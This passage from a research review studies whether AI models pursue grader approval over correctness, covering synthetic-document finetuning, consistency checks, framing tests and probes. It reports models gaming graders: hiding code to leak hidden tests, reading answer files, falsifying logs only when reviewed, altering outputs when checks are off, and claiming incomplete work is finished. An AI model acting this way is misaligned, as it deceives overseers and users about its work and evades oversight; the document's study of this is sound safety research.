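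This conclusion is more worrying for some grader experiments than for others. A model probably has no firm belief about which quotation marks its grader likes, so the style experiments mostly create new associations. The honesty experiment also has to make a model believe that OpenAI's leadership prefers a finished task to an honest report, which probably conflicts with its other training data. However, Jose and Stastny measured how a belief affects later training, whereas the contrastive method only requires the belief to affect what the model does next. The large difference between the two late copies shows that the beliefs did affect behavior. It is less certain that a model would behave the same way if its real grader changed.

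### What could distort the gap

Finetuning produces a new model, but Højmark and colleagues want to draw conclusions about the original. If the documents change anything besides the intended beliefs, the new model may not represent the original well. They reply that the documents never demonstrate behavior, and that the tests on organisms and reward hackers recovered properties those models had before the finetuning. They did not compare the original and finetuned models on a broad range of unrelated prompts.

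Their own checks found some side effects. Before training on the documents, the three organisms sided with their intended authority in 67% to 72% of test conflicts. Afterwards, they did so in 37% to 46%, still far more often than they sided with any other authority. The gpt-oss-120b reward hacker almost stopped editing test files but still cheated by writing special cases into its solutions. Sutradhar and Roger found that finetuning on a single false fact also made models worse at telling real things from invented ones.

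Sutradhar and Roger propose training a model to believe whatever fact appears in a special part of its prompt, so that each new belief doesn't need its own finetuning run. After training on 10,000 facts, Qwen3-8B treated new ones as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, and it could still tell real things from invented ones fairly well. But its beliefs were less robust to pressure than those from ordinary document finetuning. The method would also put the claim about the grader back in the prompt, where a more capable model might again recognize that it is being tested.

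Weak recall is a separate problem. The o3 checkpoints could report what each authority preferred when asked, but often didn't mention those preferences while programming. The researchers had to adjust their training recipe many times to get reliable effects. If the method found no gap in a new model, they could not easily tell whether the model ignores its grader or just didn't recall the documents.

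An organism can also recall one preference better than another. The organism that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership correctly reported European law's preference only 27% of the time. When the researchers trained it on the European documents alone, it reported that preference correctly every time. They conclude that the organism had learned both preferences but favored the one relevant to its aim, and they see this as further evidence of that aim.

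However, the protection against belief transfer is weaker when the model recalls one preference better than the other. In one transcript, the late o3 checkpoint remembered that the grader liked single quotes but not that the leadership preferred double quotes. A model in that position might assume that everyone likes single quotes and use them to be helpful. The model has to choose between the two preferences only if both influence it. The promise-breaking transcript is more convincing in this respect, because the model recalled what the leadership wanted and acted against it.

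The researchers also acknowledge that their tests cover a narrow range. Most of the tasks are short programming problems, and a model that follows its grader on these might behave differently in conversation or on a project lasting several days. The o3 trend comes from a single training run. Each reported rate comes from one finetuned copy. When the researchers repeated one setting five times with a smaller model, the final rates stayed within four points of each other, but the five runs shared most of their documents, so new documents might have produced more variation.

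Finally, the method can't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it only as a means to a further end, such as avoiding retraining so that it can pursue some other goal later. Both would use whichever quotation marks the grader prefers. To separate them, experimenters could keep the grader's preferences the same and change what the model believes about the grader's power over its training. A model that wanted high scores only for protection should lose interest in them once it believes they will never again affect its training.

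### Human raters and released models

The grader in these experiments is an automated system that scores code, so the results don't show whether models predict the approval of human raters. The users in the documents aren't raters either, because their preferences about code don't affect the model's reward. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks could make a model very sensitive to automated graders without changing how it responds to the opinions of people who once compared its answers.

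Researchers could adapt the design to human raters. One copy of a model might learn that its raters reward confidence while users want to know how uncertain it is, and the other copy might learn the reverse. In the invoice example, the documents could describe a company whose reviewers try only the order from the complaint, or one whose reviewers try every kind of order. The shop would want correct invoices in both cases. A model that submitted the four-line patch only in the first case would be choosing approval over a program that works. That choice is closer to the original question than one between two equally good coding styles.

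The o3 results also don't show how the released version of o3 behaves, because the checkpoints had no safety training. Such training might have reduced the model's tendency to favor what its grader rewards, or taught it that graders reward honesty, and ordinary tests might not distinguish these outcomes. OpenAI's released gpt-oss-120b, without modification, leaned toward the grader by 33 points on list comprehensions, so a finished model can have this tendency too. The researchers did not repeat the promise-breaking experiment on a released model.

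## Checking answers for logical consistency

Experimenters usually need an answer key or a planted error to build a disagreement case. They have neither for a forecast about 2035 or a judgment that no human expert can match. But they can still run a *consistency check*, in which they ask a model several related questions and see whether the answers contradict each other. If they do, at least one answer is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

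### Finding an error without knowing the truth

Suppose a model gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning an election and, when asked separately, a 55% chance of not winning. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 115%. Together the answers are 15 points too high, so at least one of them must be off by 7.5 points or more. We can work this out without knowing anything about the election.

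Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, state the general rule. Let $f$ be the model and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ its inputs. Experimenters choose a relation $P$ that people can verify among the inputs, and a relation $Q$ that must hold among the correct outputs whenever $P$ holds. The model is consistent with respect to $P$ and $Q$ if, for all inputs,

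$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q\big(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots\big).$$

In the election example, $P$ is that one question is the negation of the other, and $Q$ is that the two probabilities add up to 1. Experimenters only need to understand how the questions relate, which can be easy even when they could never answer them.

### Chess engines, forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. It rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling can't change who is winning, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A search designed to find failures found up to nine times more of them than random sampling.

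Leela has no raters whose approval it could predict, so inconsistency alone is not evidence that a model is predicting approval. It may just reflect limited ability. When the researchers let Leela search eight times as many positions before answering, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

They then asked two OpenAI models for forecasts. The table shows how often each model seriously violated a check (by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1).

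| Check | What must hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording the question leaves the answer unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | For example, the 100-meter record never gets slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | $P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$ | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the serious paraphrasing violations. GPT-4 did much better than the older model on the three simpler checks but only a little better on Bayes' rule, which again seems to reflect limited ability.

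In the third test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant suspects bail. For 78 of 1,560 suspects (5%), it denied bail but then granted it when the researchers made the same suspect's criminal record worse. An extra crime should not help a suspect get bail, even though lawyers may disagree about whether that suspect should get it.

### How consistency relates to accuracy

A follow-up, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), put ten checks on a common scale by treating a model's probabilities as prices for bets. In the election example, someone could charge the model 60 cents for a ticket that pays \$1 if the candidate wins, and 55 cents for another that pays \$1 if the candidate doesn't. The seller collects \$1.15 and pays out \$1 whatever happens.

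Their *arbitrage metric* is the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee in a market whose prices follow a logarithmic rule. If the model gives probability $p$ to an event and $q$ to its negation, the metric is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

For 60% and 55%, this is about 0.023, more than twice the 0.01 that Paleka and colleagues count as a failure. Errors near 0% or 100% weigh more. A pair of 50% and 60% scores 0.010, while a pair of 89% and 1% scores 0.057, although both add up to ten points more or less than 100%. With the 0.01 threshold, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of negation checks on questions from forecasting websites.

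The researchers also measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that didn't, so lower scores are better. On a check of conditional probabilities, more consistent models were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. On the negation check, the correlation was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that consistency and accuracy are correlated partly because better models do better at both.

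Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found that consistency and accuracy were strongly related in newer models. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 overlapping outcomes for a stock's return the next day, then measured inconsistency as the largest profit that bets on any combination of the outcomes could guarantee. The models' rankings by consistency and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. But the guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models, while their Brier scores, which measure accuracy, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. A model can therefore be far more consistent than another but only slightly more accurate. Consistency also depended on the prompt, and irrelevant details in it could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold.

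### Framing pairs as a separating test

Consistency checks can help separate the two hypotheses if the raters are inconsistent in a known way. People often judge the same facts differently when the wording changes. *CogBias* (2026) recounts a famous problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, in which "200 saved" and "400 die" describe the same outcome but lead people to take different risks. If raters approve of different answers to two such descriptions, a model that predicts their approval should also give different answers, while a model that tracks what is good should give the same answer to both.

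Suppose the shop with the invoice bug can install a quick fix today or wait a week for a complete one. In one prompt, the quick fix gets 900 of every 1,000 refund invoices right; in the other, it gets 100 of every 1,000 wrong. Raters who see the first prompt prefer the advice to install the fix today 70% of the time, while a separate group who see the second prefer it only 40% of the time. An approval-predicting model should recommend installing the fix in the first case and waiting in the second. Experimenters can detect this switch without deciding which advice is better.

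The model and the raters should each see only one version at a time. A rater who saw both would probably want the same advice for both, and a model predicting that rater's approval would give it. Experimenters also need to measure which answers raters approve of, because these may differ from the answers the raters would give themselves. For example, a rater who believes a misleading description may still recognize a good explanation of why it is misleading.

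A switch could also have other causes. The model may have picked up people's reactions to wording from its training text, or it may be sensitive to any change in the prompt. To tell these apart, experimenters could look for raters whose reactions differ from the public's. Perhaps accountants ignore the difference between "900 right" and "100 wrong" but object more to a "write-off" than to a "discount" of the same amount, while most people do the reverse. If accountants had rated the model, the explanations would predict these results:

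| Explanation | Wording that sways only the accountants | Wording that sways only the public | New layout that sways nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodness-tracking | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| Approval-prediction | Answer shifts | Same answer | Same answer |
| Imitation of human text | Same answer | Answer shifts | Same answer |
| Sensitivity to any change | Answer shifts | Answer shifts | Answer shifts |

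In practice the shifts would vary in size, so the test would need many pairs and would have to compare the size of each shift in the raters and in the model. Experimenters should also check that the reward model shares the raters' inconsistency, because otherwise the final model would have had little chance to learn it.

### Studies that come close

Several studies compare models' inconsistencies with those of people in general, though not with those of the raters who trained the models. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the closest in design, paired survey questions with altered versions. Some alterations are known to sway people, such as starting a question with "Wouldn't you agree", while others, such as typos, don't sway people and served as controls.

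Tjuatja and colleagues compared Llama 2 base models with versions trained by RLHF. The RLHF versions generally reacted less to changes to survey questions that sway people's answers. They reacted more to typos and scrambled letters, by 81% on average in the settings where both versions reacted significantly. If RLHF had taught these models their raters' reactions to wording, we would expect them to react more to the changes that sway people. But the raters probably judged few answers to survey questions of this kind, so their feedback may have contained little of this bias.

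In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 the questions that 553 Americans had answered before the 2020 presidential election. For each respondent, they told GPT-5 to answer as someone of the same age, gender, education and home state, and to give its first impression.

| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 100% when adding the chances of Trump and Biden winning a state | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |
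| "A and B" judged likelier than A or than B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those errors where "A and B" was judged likelier than both | 37.0% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 did not reproduce people's inconsistencies even when asked to role-play those people. People who made more errors with "and" did not tend to make more with "or" (a correlation of 0.03), but GPT-5's errors with the two words were almost perfectly correlated (0.97).

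The first row of the table probably makes GPT-5 look more consistent than it is. The six questions about single states came first, and GPT-5 had access to its last seven answers, so it could make each pair add up. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) asked the newer GPT-5.1 about events and their opposites in separate queries, each with its own web search. Their figures imply that the two probabilities typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%.

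The comparison with people is good evidence that GPT-5 doesn't simply imitate human judgments. It is only weak evidence against the idea that GPT-5 predicts approval, because a rater who gives inconsistent probabilities may still prefer a model that gives consistent ones.

Even when a model resembles people, it may do so only partly. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested two predictions of support theory, a psychological account of how people judge probabilities. People's separate estimates for three mutually exclusive possibilities tend to add up to more than 100%, and listing the possibilities that a description covers tends to raise its estimated probability. Jev, a model that answers with a probability instead of text, showed the first effect, with totals averaging 114%, but not the second. Qwen3.8-27B showed neither, and its totals averaged 71%. Li, He and Li also repeated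 every question to Jev. The sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 100% by about five times as much as random variation would explain.

*CogBias* describes earlier research in which models showed framing effects about as large as people's, with instruction-tuned models sometimes reacting more strongly. Human feedback could explain this, but *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that pretraining shapes a model's pattern of biases more than instruction tuning does. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that models may acquire such tendencies from human text without any reward. Some shifts also don't resemble human bias. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's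 moral judgment.

Questions with known answers would make the test more informative, because experimenters could see which of two conflicting answers is wrong. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) provides simple numerical comparisons in which the wording pushes models' errors in a predictable direction. *FramingQA* (2026) provides questions on law, medicine, finance and robotics, in which the same fact is tested by naming either the correct answer or a wrong one. Researchers would still have to find out which answers raters approve of under each wording before they could use these questions to test whether a model predicts approval.

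### Why passing proves less than failing

A contradiction proves that a model has made an error, but a set of answers can be consistent and still wrong. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains why with a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. The theorem shows that nobody can guarantee a profit by betting against a set of probabilities if and only if some probability distribution fits them all. That distribution can still describe the world very badly. Andrews adds that choices, too, can be consistent with each other while serving a bad objective.

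Some consistent answers are useless. A forecaster who answers every question with a probability of 50% passes Paleka and colleagues' checks for negation and paraphrasing. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% passes every check that Andrews and Sarkar could devise.

Raters who are mistaken but consistent are a more serious problem for telling the two hypotheses apart. Suppose the raters are 90% sure that rounding cents causes the wrong invoice totals, and 10% sure that it doesn't. A human simulator that reports their beliefs gives probabilities that add up to 100% and don't change when someone rewords the question. A direct translator that knows about the refunds passes the same checks. Consistency checks can therefore expose approval-prediction only where the raters' judgments conflict with each other. The same problem affects probes that researchers train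 to find consistent answers inside a model.

Experimenters can strengthen the check by adding a question whose answer they can verify. If rounding caused the wrong totals, an order with a refund but only whole-dollar prices should get the right total. A model that reports the raters' beliefs consistently would have to predict that, but anyone can place the order and see that the total is wrong. This adds a factual test to the logical one, but it only works for beliefs whose consequences people can verify.

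### Training on the checks

Early attempts to make models more truthful by removing inconsistencies mostly improved only the kinds of consistency they targeted. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to also consider the opposite of each question, serious negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious paraphrasing violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to related questions to remove contradictions. This made it more consistent on the checks it used, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other checks.

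Yuan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Winning by at least five can't be likelier than winning by at least one. The obvious compromise is to set both to 45%. This improves both forecasts if the right probabilities are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast worse, since that one was already right.

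Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller model to read GPT-5.1's reasoning behind a group of related forecasts, then choose which forecasts to change and revise them. The training rewarded revised forecasts that were accurate, consistent with each other and close to the originals.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −82% to −90% |
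| Smallest adjustment that removes every contradiction | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained model asked to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction were less accurate than the trained model, and one was less accurate than the original forecasts. The trained model had also learned from the outcomes of past questions, so its gain in accuracy does not show how much consistency training could help without those outcomes.

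Training for consistency alone has had mixed effects on accuracy. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), it raised accuracy from 42.0% to 51.5% on one set of trivia questions, but on another set the trained system scored 59.0%, compared with 61.0% without the training. Training for accuracy can improve consistency, but not evenly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on forecasting reduced violations on the arbitrage metric by 15% overall, while consistency on negations got worse.

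A model can usually remove a contradiction in more than one way. *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a model when the rules it states match its behavior. If the model states that it refuses a kind of request but complies with one, it can earn the reward by refusing such requests or by relaxing the rule. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) trains AI judges to make their overall verdicts fit their verdicts on individual rules. The individual verdicts come from the model's own answers before training, so a judge that misreads a rule could earn the reward by applying the same misreading consistently.

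The framing test would have the same problem. If a model that predicts approval were trained to answer both versions of the quick-fix question alike, it could give whichever answer raters approve of more on average. It would then pass the test while still predicting approval rather than which fix is better for the shop. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy consistency measures in this way without becoming more accurate, and suggest having an adversary invent new checks that the model is likely to fail. Experimenters who want to use framing pairs as evidence should at least keep some kinds of framing out of training.

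## Observing grader-directed behavior in frontier models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers altered a model, a prompt or a rater. They can also observe how frontier models behave on ordinary work and standard tests. Developers did not set out to make these models care about graders, so any sign that they do comes from the training used for real products. But these observations often lack controls, and some are of training checkpoints rather than released models.

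### Graders in o3's written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and some of that text is about how someone will grade the answer. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call this *metagaming* in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), on OpenAI's alignment blog. They use the term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario, and they tracked it in o3 checkpoints saved before any safety training.

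On alignment tests, the share of transcripts in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On hard engineering tasks this share stayed at zero, but other kinds of metagaming increased. The model wrote about what hidden tests might check, and it searched its files for a grader more and more often. It may have found grading scripts this way in training, so the search could be a habit. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because on one test metagaming rose while reasoning length stayed about the same.

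Safety training then had very different effects on different tests. The table shows how often the reasoning included metagaming.

| Test | Late training checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Records that the model has a motive to falsify | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| An exam on which a high score blocks the model's deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |

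On the second test, misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming fell with it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the released model had learned to keep honest records for good reasons or still thought about graders without writing it down. Written metagaming is rare in everyday use. They confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, and in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex.

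*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test of the same o3 training run. The model has to output a number, and a field in the prompt hints that an odd number earns reward, contrary to the instructions. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3 did. It also decoded a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language known for being hard to read. But it didn't choose the hinted number when the field had a name like "cost" or "loss", so it was not just following any conspicuous hint.

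Other results from this test are harder to interpret. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt explicitly forbade it, and even when an audit was almost certain. This looks like an ingrained habit, but it is also consistent with pursuing reward, because the model's reasoning often dismissed the threat of human review as a bluff.

### Awareness that Claude models don't write down

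Anthropic has looked for awareness of graders in its models' activations as well as their writing. Digital Applied (2026) summarizes the findings in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In coding environments with a high risk of gaming the grader, about 24% of training episodes contained hidden awareness of being graded, and 6% were actively exploitative. The model almost never put this awareness into words. In deployment, the rate was about 3%.

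According to the same summary, the awareness affected how the model presented its work but not the code itself. The model added hedges, phrases like "as you asked" and displays of transparency. Such a model might submit the same fix for the invoice bug whether or not it senses a grader, but describe the fix differently when it does. An experiment that compared only the code would miss this. The 24% comes from environments chosen for their risk, so it doesn't measure how common the awareness is in training overall.

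Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes tests run before the model's release. *New Claude Opus 4.8*, a guide to the model, reports that Anthropic again found signs of grader awareness in the activations that were missing from the written reasoning. The guide reports unprompted awareness of this kind in about 5% of sampled episodes.

### Cheating on METR's tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated a finished model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to estimate its *time horizon* (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

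GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained details of the expected answer. The estimate of its ability depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
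|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures reliable, but they show how much passing a grader can differ from doing the task, even for a finished model. They are weaker evidence of the model's motives. METR was measuring ability, so it didn't test whether the model would have behaved differently with another grader. It also warns that the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

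### Apparent success on work that is hard to check

Ryan Greenblatt described a subtler problem in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). On large tasks that are hard to check, the released models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often left out difficult parts, claimed to have finished and played down problems. Greenblatt calls this *apparent-success-seeking*. The evidence comes mainly from Greenblatt's own work with the models.

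In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. It described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. In another case, a model ran a setup script that failed with error messages, then reported that the machines were ready.

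Lack of skill explains some of these failures, as Greenblatt acknowledges, but probably not all of them. When asked whether it had followed all the instructions, the model typically admitted at once that it hadn't. It also responded to a mere hint from a human user, but often answered an AI reviewer's objections with excuses, such as a nonexistent deadline. These excuses often persuaded the reviewers. Runs in which the model cheated and exaggerated could look better than runs in which it achieved more, much as approval and correctness diverged in the human studies.

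Greenblatt attributes much of the behavior, perhaps most of it, to a "kludge of motivations" that did well in training, along with motivated reasoning. He doesn't conclude that the models are deliberately pursuing approval. The behavior probably arose because training rewarded incomplete work when the grader couldn't tell it was incomplete. For example, a model that skipped the parts where it might visibly fail may have scored better than one that tried them.

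Greenblatt's post describes one person's experience with unusually difficult tasks, which agents often worked on for long periods without supervision. Greenblatt expects these problems to be less common when people work closely with a model on typical programming tasks. He gives a 70% chance that the behavior will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but thinks it will very likely persist where even experts disagree about what good work is.

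### Attempts to measure it

Researchers can measure apparent success by scoring the same work twice, once with a check that a model can game and once with one it can't. The difference between the two scores is a version of the approval gap. In a small test inspired by Greenblatt's post, a developer asked four models to improve a spam filter by adding new examples to its prompt. The models could see the test messages, and copying them into the prompt would raise the score without making the filter better.

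GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never copied the messages in 20 attempts each. Gemini 2.5 Pro copied them in 11 attempts and Qwen3-coder in 15, and only two of these 26 answers disclosed it. After the developer complained about the copying, the next answer still contained copied messages in five of the 26 cases. The developer counted how often the models copied messages but did not run the improved filters on fresh ones, so the size of the gap is unknown.

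*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested released models in eight settings. In one, a customer service agent is supposed to send every customer a link for rating the conversation. The paper measures how much more often the agent omits the link with an angry customer than with a friendly one. This comparison cancels out omissions unrelated to the customer's mood, and serving the company gives the agent no reason to treat the two customers differently.

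They also compared four models with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning for reasoning. The training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Since the models had trained on programming problems, the larger increase in coding could come from habits that carried over best to similar tasks. But the increase outside coding suggests that the models had learned more than programming tricks.

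Varying how long models reason might help show whether they game on impulse or on purpose. Longer reasoning might lead a model to game less if it games on impulse, and to find more opportunities if it games on purpose. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found slightly more gaming at high reasoning effort than at low effort in every model they compared. However, the two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning, and every model had some setting where more effort reduced gaming. The evidence for deliberate gaming is therefore weak, and it may well differ between models.

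### Reflexes or pursuit of reward

In August 2026, researchers and other close observers of these models argued online about what such behavior has in common. One side held that the bad behavior people see in everyday use is mostly reflexes left over from training. The other pointed to growing evidence that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants.

The best evidence that the behavior is a reflex is that it serves its supposed purpose so badly. Some Claude models use stock phrases that were probably meant to please a judge during training. A user can explain that the phrases are annoying, and the model will agree, describe the problem accurately and keep using them. One participant used GPT-5.6 Sol almost every day, for programming and for discussing software design, and could not recall it ever cheating. A model that treated every request as a graded exercise would waste a lot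 of effort looking for graders that don't exist.

The other side could cite o3's reasoning about graders and the contrastive experiments, in which models changed their coding style or broke promises depending on what they believed the grader rewarded. Its supporters also said that models cheat fairly regularly in ordinary programming, and that one person's good experience is weak evidence against this.

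The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. The main advocate of reflexes accepted that models pursue reward flexibly on tasks that look graded, such as benchmark problems, but thought that they mostly switch to another way of working with real users. This would reconcile METR's results with that participant's experience. Another participant suggested that the important difference is how long a model works without a human checking in. Tasks that look graded also tend to be long and unsupervised, so everyday experience can't separate the two explanations. Experimenters could test them by giving a model the same long task with and without a visible score, and with and without regular check-ins.

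As with the invoice reviewers, experimenters can separate reflexes from pursuit of reward by changing what the model believes earns the reward. The user's complaint about stock phrases is a weak version of this test, because the user isn't the grader. Suppose a model oversells its work, and experimenters convince it of one of two things:

| What drives the overselling | The user dislikes it, but the grader rewards it | The grader penalizes it, but the user likes it |
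|---|---|---|
| A reflex | Continues | Continues |
| Pursuit of the user's approval | Stops | Continues |
| Pursuit of the grader's approval | Continues | Stops |

A model that ignores the user's complaint might therefore be acting on reflex, or might still be acting to get a grader's approval, and only the last column distinguishes the two. The experiment has to change what the grader checks or rewards. Changing only whether a task looks graded isn't enough, since the look of a test could trigger a reflex.

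### Changing what the grader can see

Other researchers ran tests of this kind in 2026 on two released models, DeepSeek v4 Pro and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They asked DeepSeek to make a dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing their appearance. DeepSeek could measure both the speed and the appearance itself, but the automatic check on its submission was switched off. In 2 of 77 runs, it met the time limit by changing the charts' appearance, noted that nothing would catch this, and marked the work as ready.

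The researchers resumed one of these runs many times from just before the model's decision. When they added a notice that the check was working again, the cheating disappeared. A notice that the check was still off made little difference, so a reminder of the check can't by itself explain the result. At least in this run, the model was apparently responding to the chance of failing the check.

In another run, the computer was busy and the timings were unreliable. DeepSeek convinced itself that its code would be fast enough on a quieter machine, although no measurement had been under the limit. This time, turning the check back on didn't stop the model from marking its work as ready, which it did in 73 of 96 continuations with the check off and in 55 of 57 with it on. It reasoned that if its code failed the check, it could try again. The same model on the same task thus met the criterion for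 pursuing the grader's approval in one run but not in another.

DeepSeek was over ten times as likely to write code specifically to pass a faulty test when failing a single test meant no reward as when it would still get partial credit. The right answer was the same in both cases, so a simple habit of satisfying every test doesn't explain the difference.

The results for gpt-oss-120b are better evidence of flexible pursuit. The model had to find a secret number using a limited number of guesses and unreliable hints, and the rules forbade any other method. It often cheated by reading the file that contained the answer. When told that a grader would review all its commands, it cheated much less. When told that the grader would review only its log of guesses, it cheated about as often as before, in 45 of 94 runs, but in 26 of those it also invented log entries. It falsified the log only when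 someone was going to read it, which a fixed reflex would not do.

All these tests rely on text the model reads during the task, in the prompt, a notice or a file, and a more capable model might recognize that text as part of a test. The researchers suggest instead using synthetic documents to teach one copy of a model that people review such code and another copy that nobody does.

### What written reasoning can and can't show

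If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a grader, that is weak evidence that the model ignored the grader, because a model can act on a belief it never states. When DeepSeek reported measurements it had never made, its reasoning contained no plan to deceive anyone, and often little more than a decision to write up the work. The activations of Claude models suggested that the models were aware of graders their reasoning didn't mention.

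A model can also discuss graders without obeying them. On one alignment test, o3 reasoned about reward more often and in more varied ways as training went on, but it misbehaved about as often as before. DeepSeek sometimes planned to answer honestly, then dropped the plan with a sentence like "Wait, I just want to pass." When the researchers repeatedly replaced such sentences with other continuations, the rate of cheating fell by only about five percentage points, and the true effect could have been zero.

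Comparisons between models have the same problem. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that models wrote more about ways to score well after reinforcement learning than before it, but could not tell whether the models thought about this more or only wrote it down more often.

A model's written reasoning can still include things that its final answer leaves out. In another task, gpt-oss-120b got around a check that it was supposed to pass. When asked whether the work was complete and correct, in 92% of cases it acknowledged in its reasoning that it wasn't, but it told the user so in only 33%. METR regards it as a good sign that OpenAI avoids training against the chain of thought, since such training could teach models to conceal their intentions. METR also says it might worry more if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

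## Looking for separate internal representations of truth and approval

The tests of Claude models suggest that activations can contain information about graders that a model never writes down. Researchers can also look there for truth and approval by training one probe to predict whether a statement is true and another to predict whether the model's raters would accept it. If both probes work and don't just measure the same thing, the activations contain separable information about truth and approval.

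### How researchers train a probe

For every word fragment a model reads, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long. To train a truth probe, researchers show the model statements that they know to be true or false and record the list from one layer, usually at the end of the statement. They then fit a weight to each number. If $\phi(x)$ is the list for statement $x$, the probe's output is

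$$p(x) = \sigma\big(\theta^{\top}\phi(x) + b\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the function that reward models use to turn scores into probabilities. The product $\theta^{\top}\phi(x)$ means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up. With only two numbers, 1 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1 and no constant, the sum is 1.5 and the output is 82%.

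Training the classifier adjusts its weights to reduce $-\log p(x)$ for true statements and $-\log(1-p(x))$ for false ones, while the model stays fixed. The weights define a direction in activation space, and a statement scores higher the further its activations lie in that direction. Researchers prefer a simple classifier because a more powerful one might compute the answer itself, even if the model had not.

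Researchers then test the probe on new statements. They often score it by AUROC, as with the tampering datasets. Here, AUROC is how often the probe ranks a true statement above a false one.

An endorsement probe uses the same formula, but its labels are 1 for statements that the raters accept and 0 for statements they reject.

### Why the statements must cross truth with endorsement

Take the shop with the invoice bug, and suppose its reviewers blame the rounding of cents.

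| | Reviewers accept it | Reviewers reject it |
|---|---|---|
| True | Some orders with refunds get the wrong total. | The way the program stores refunds causes the wrong totals. |
| False | The rounding of cents causes the wrong totals. | The customer's printer causes the wrong totals. |

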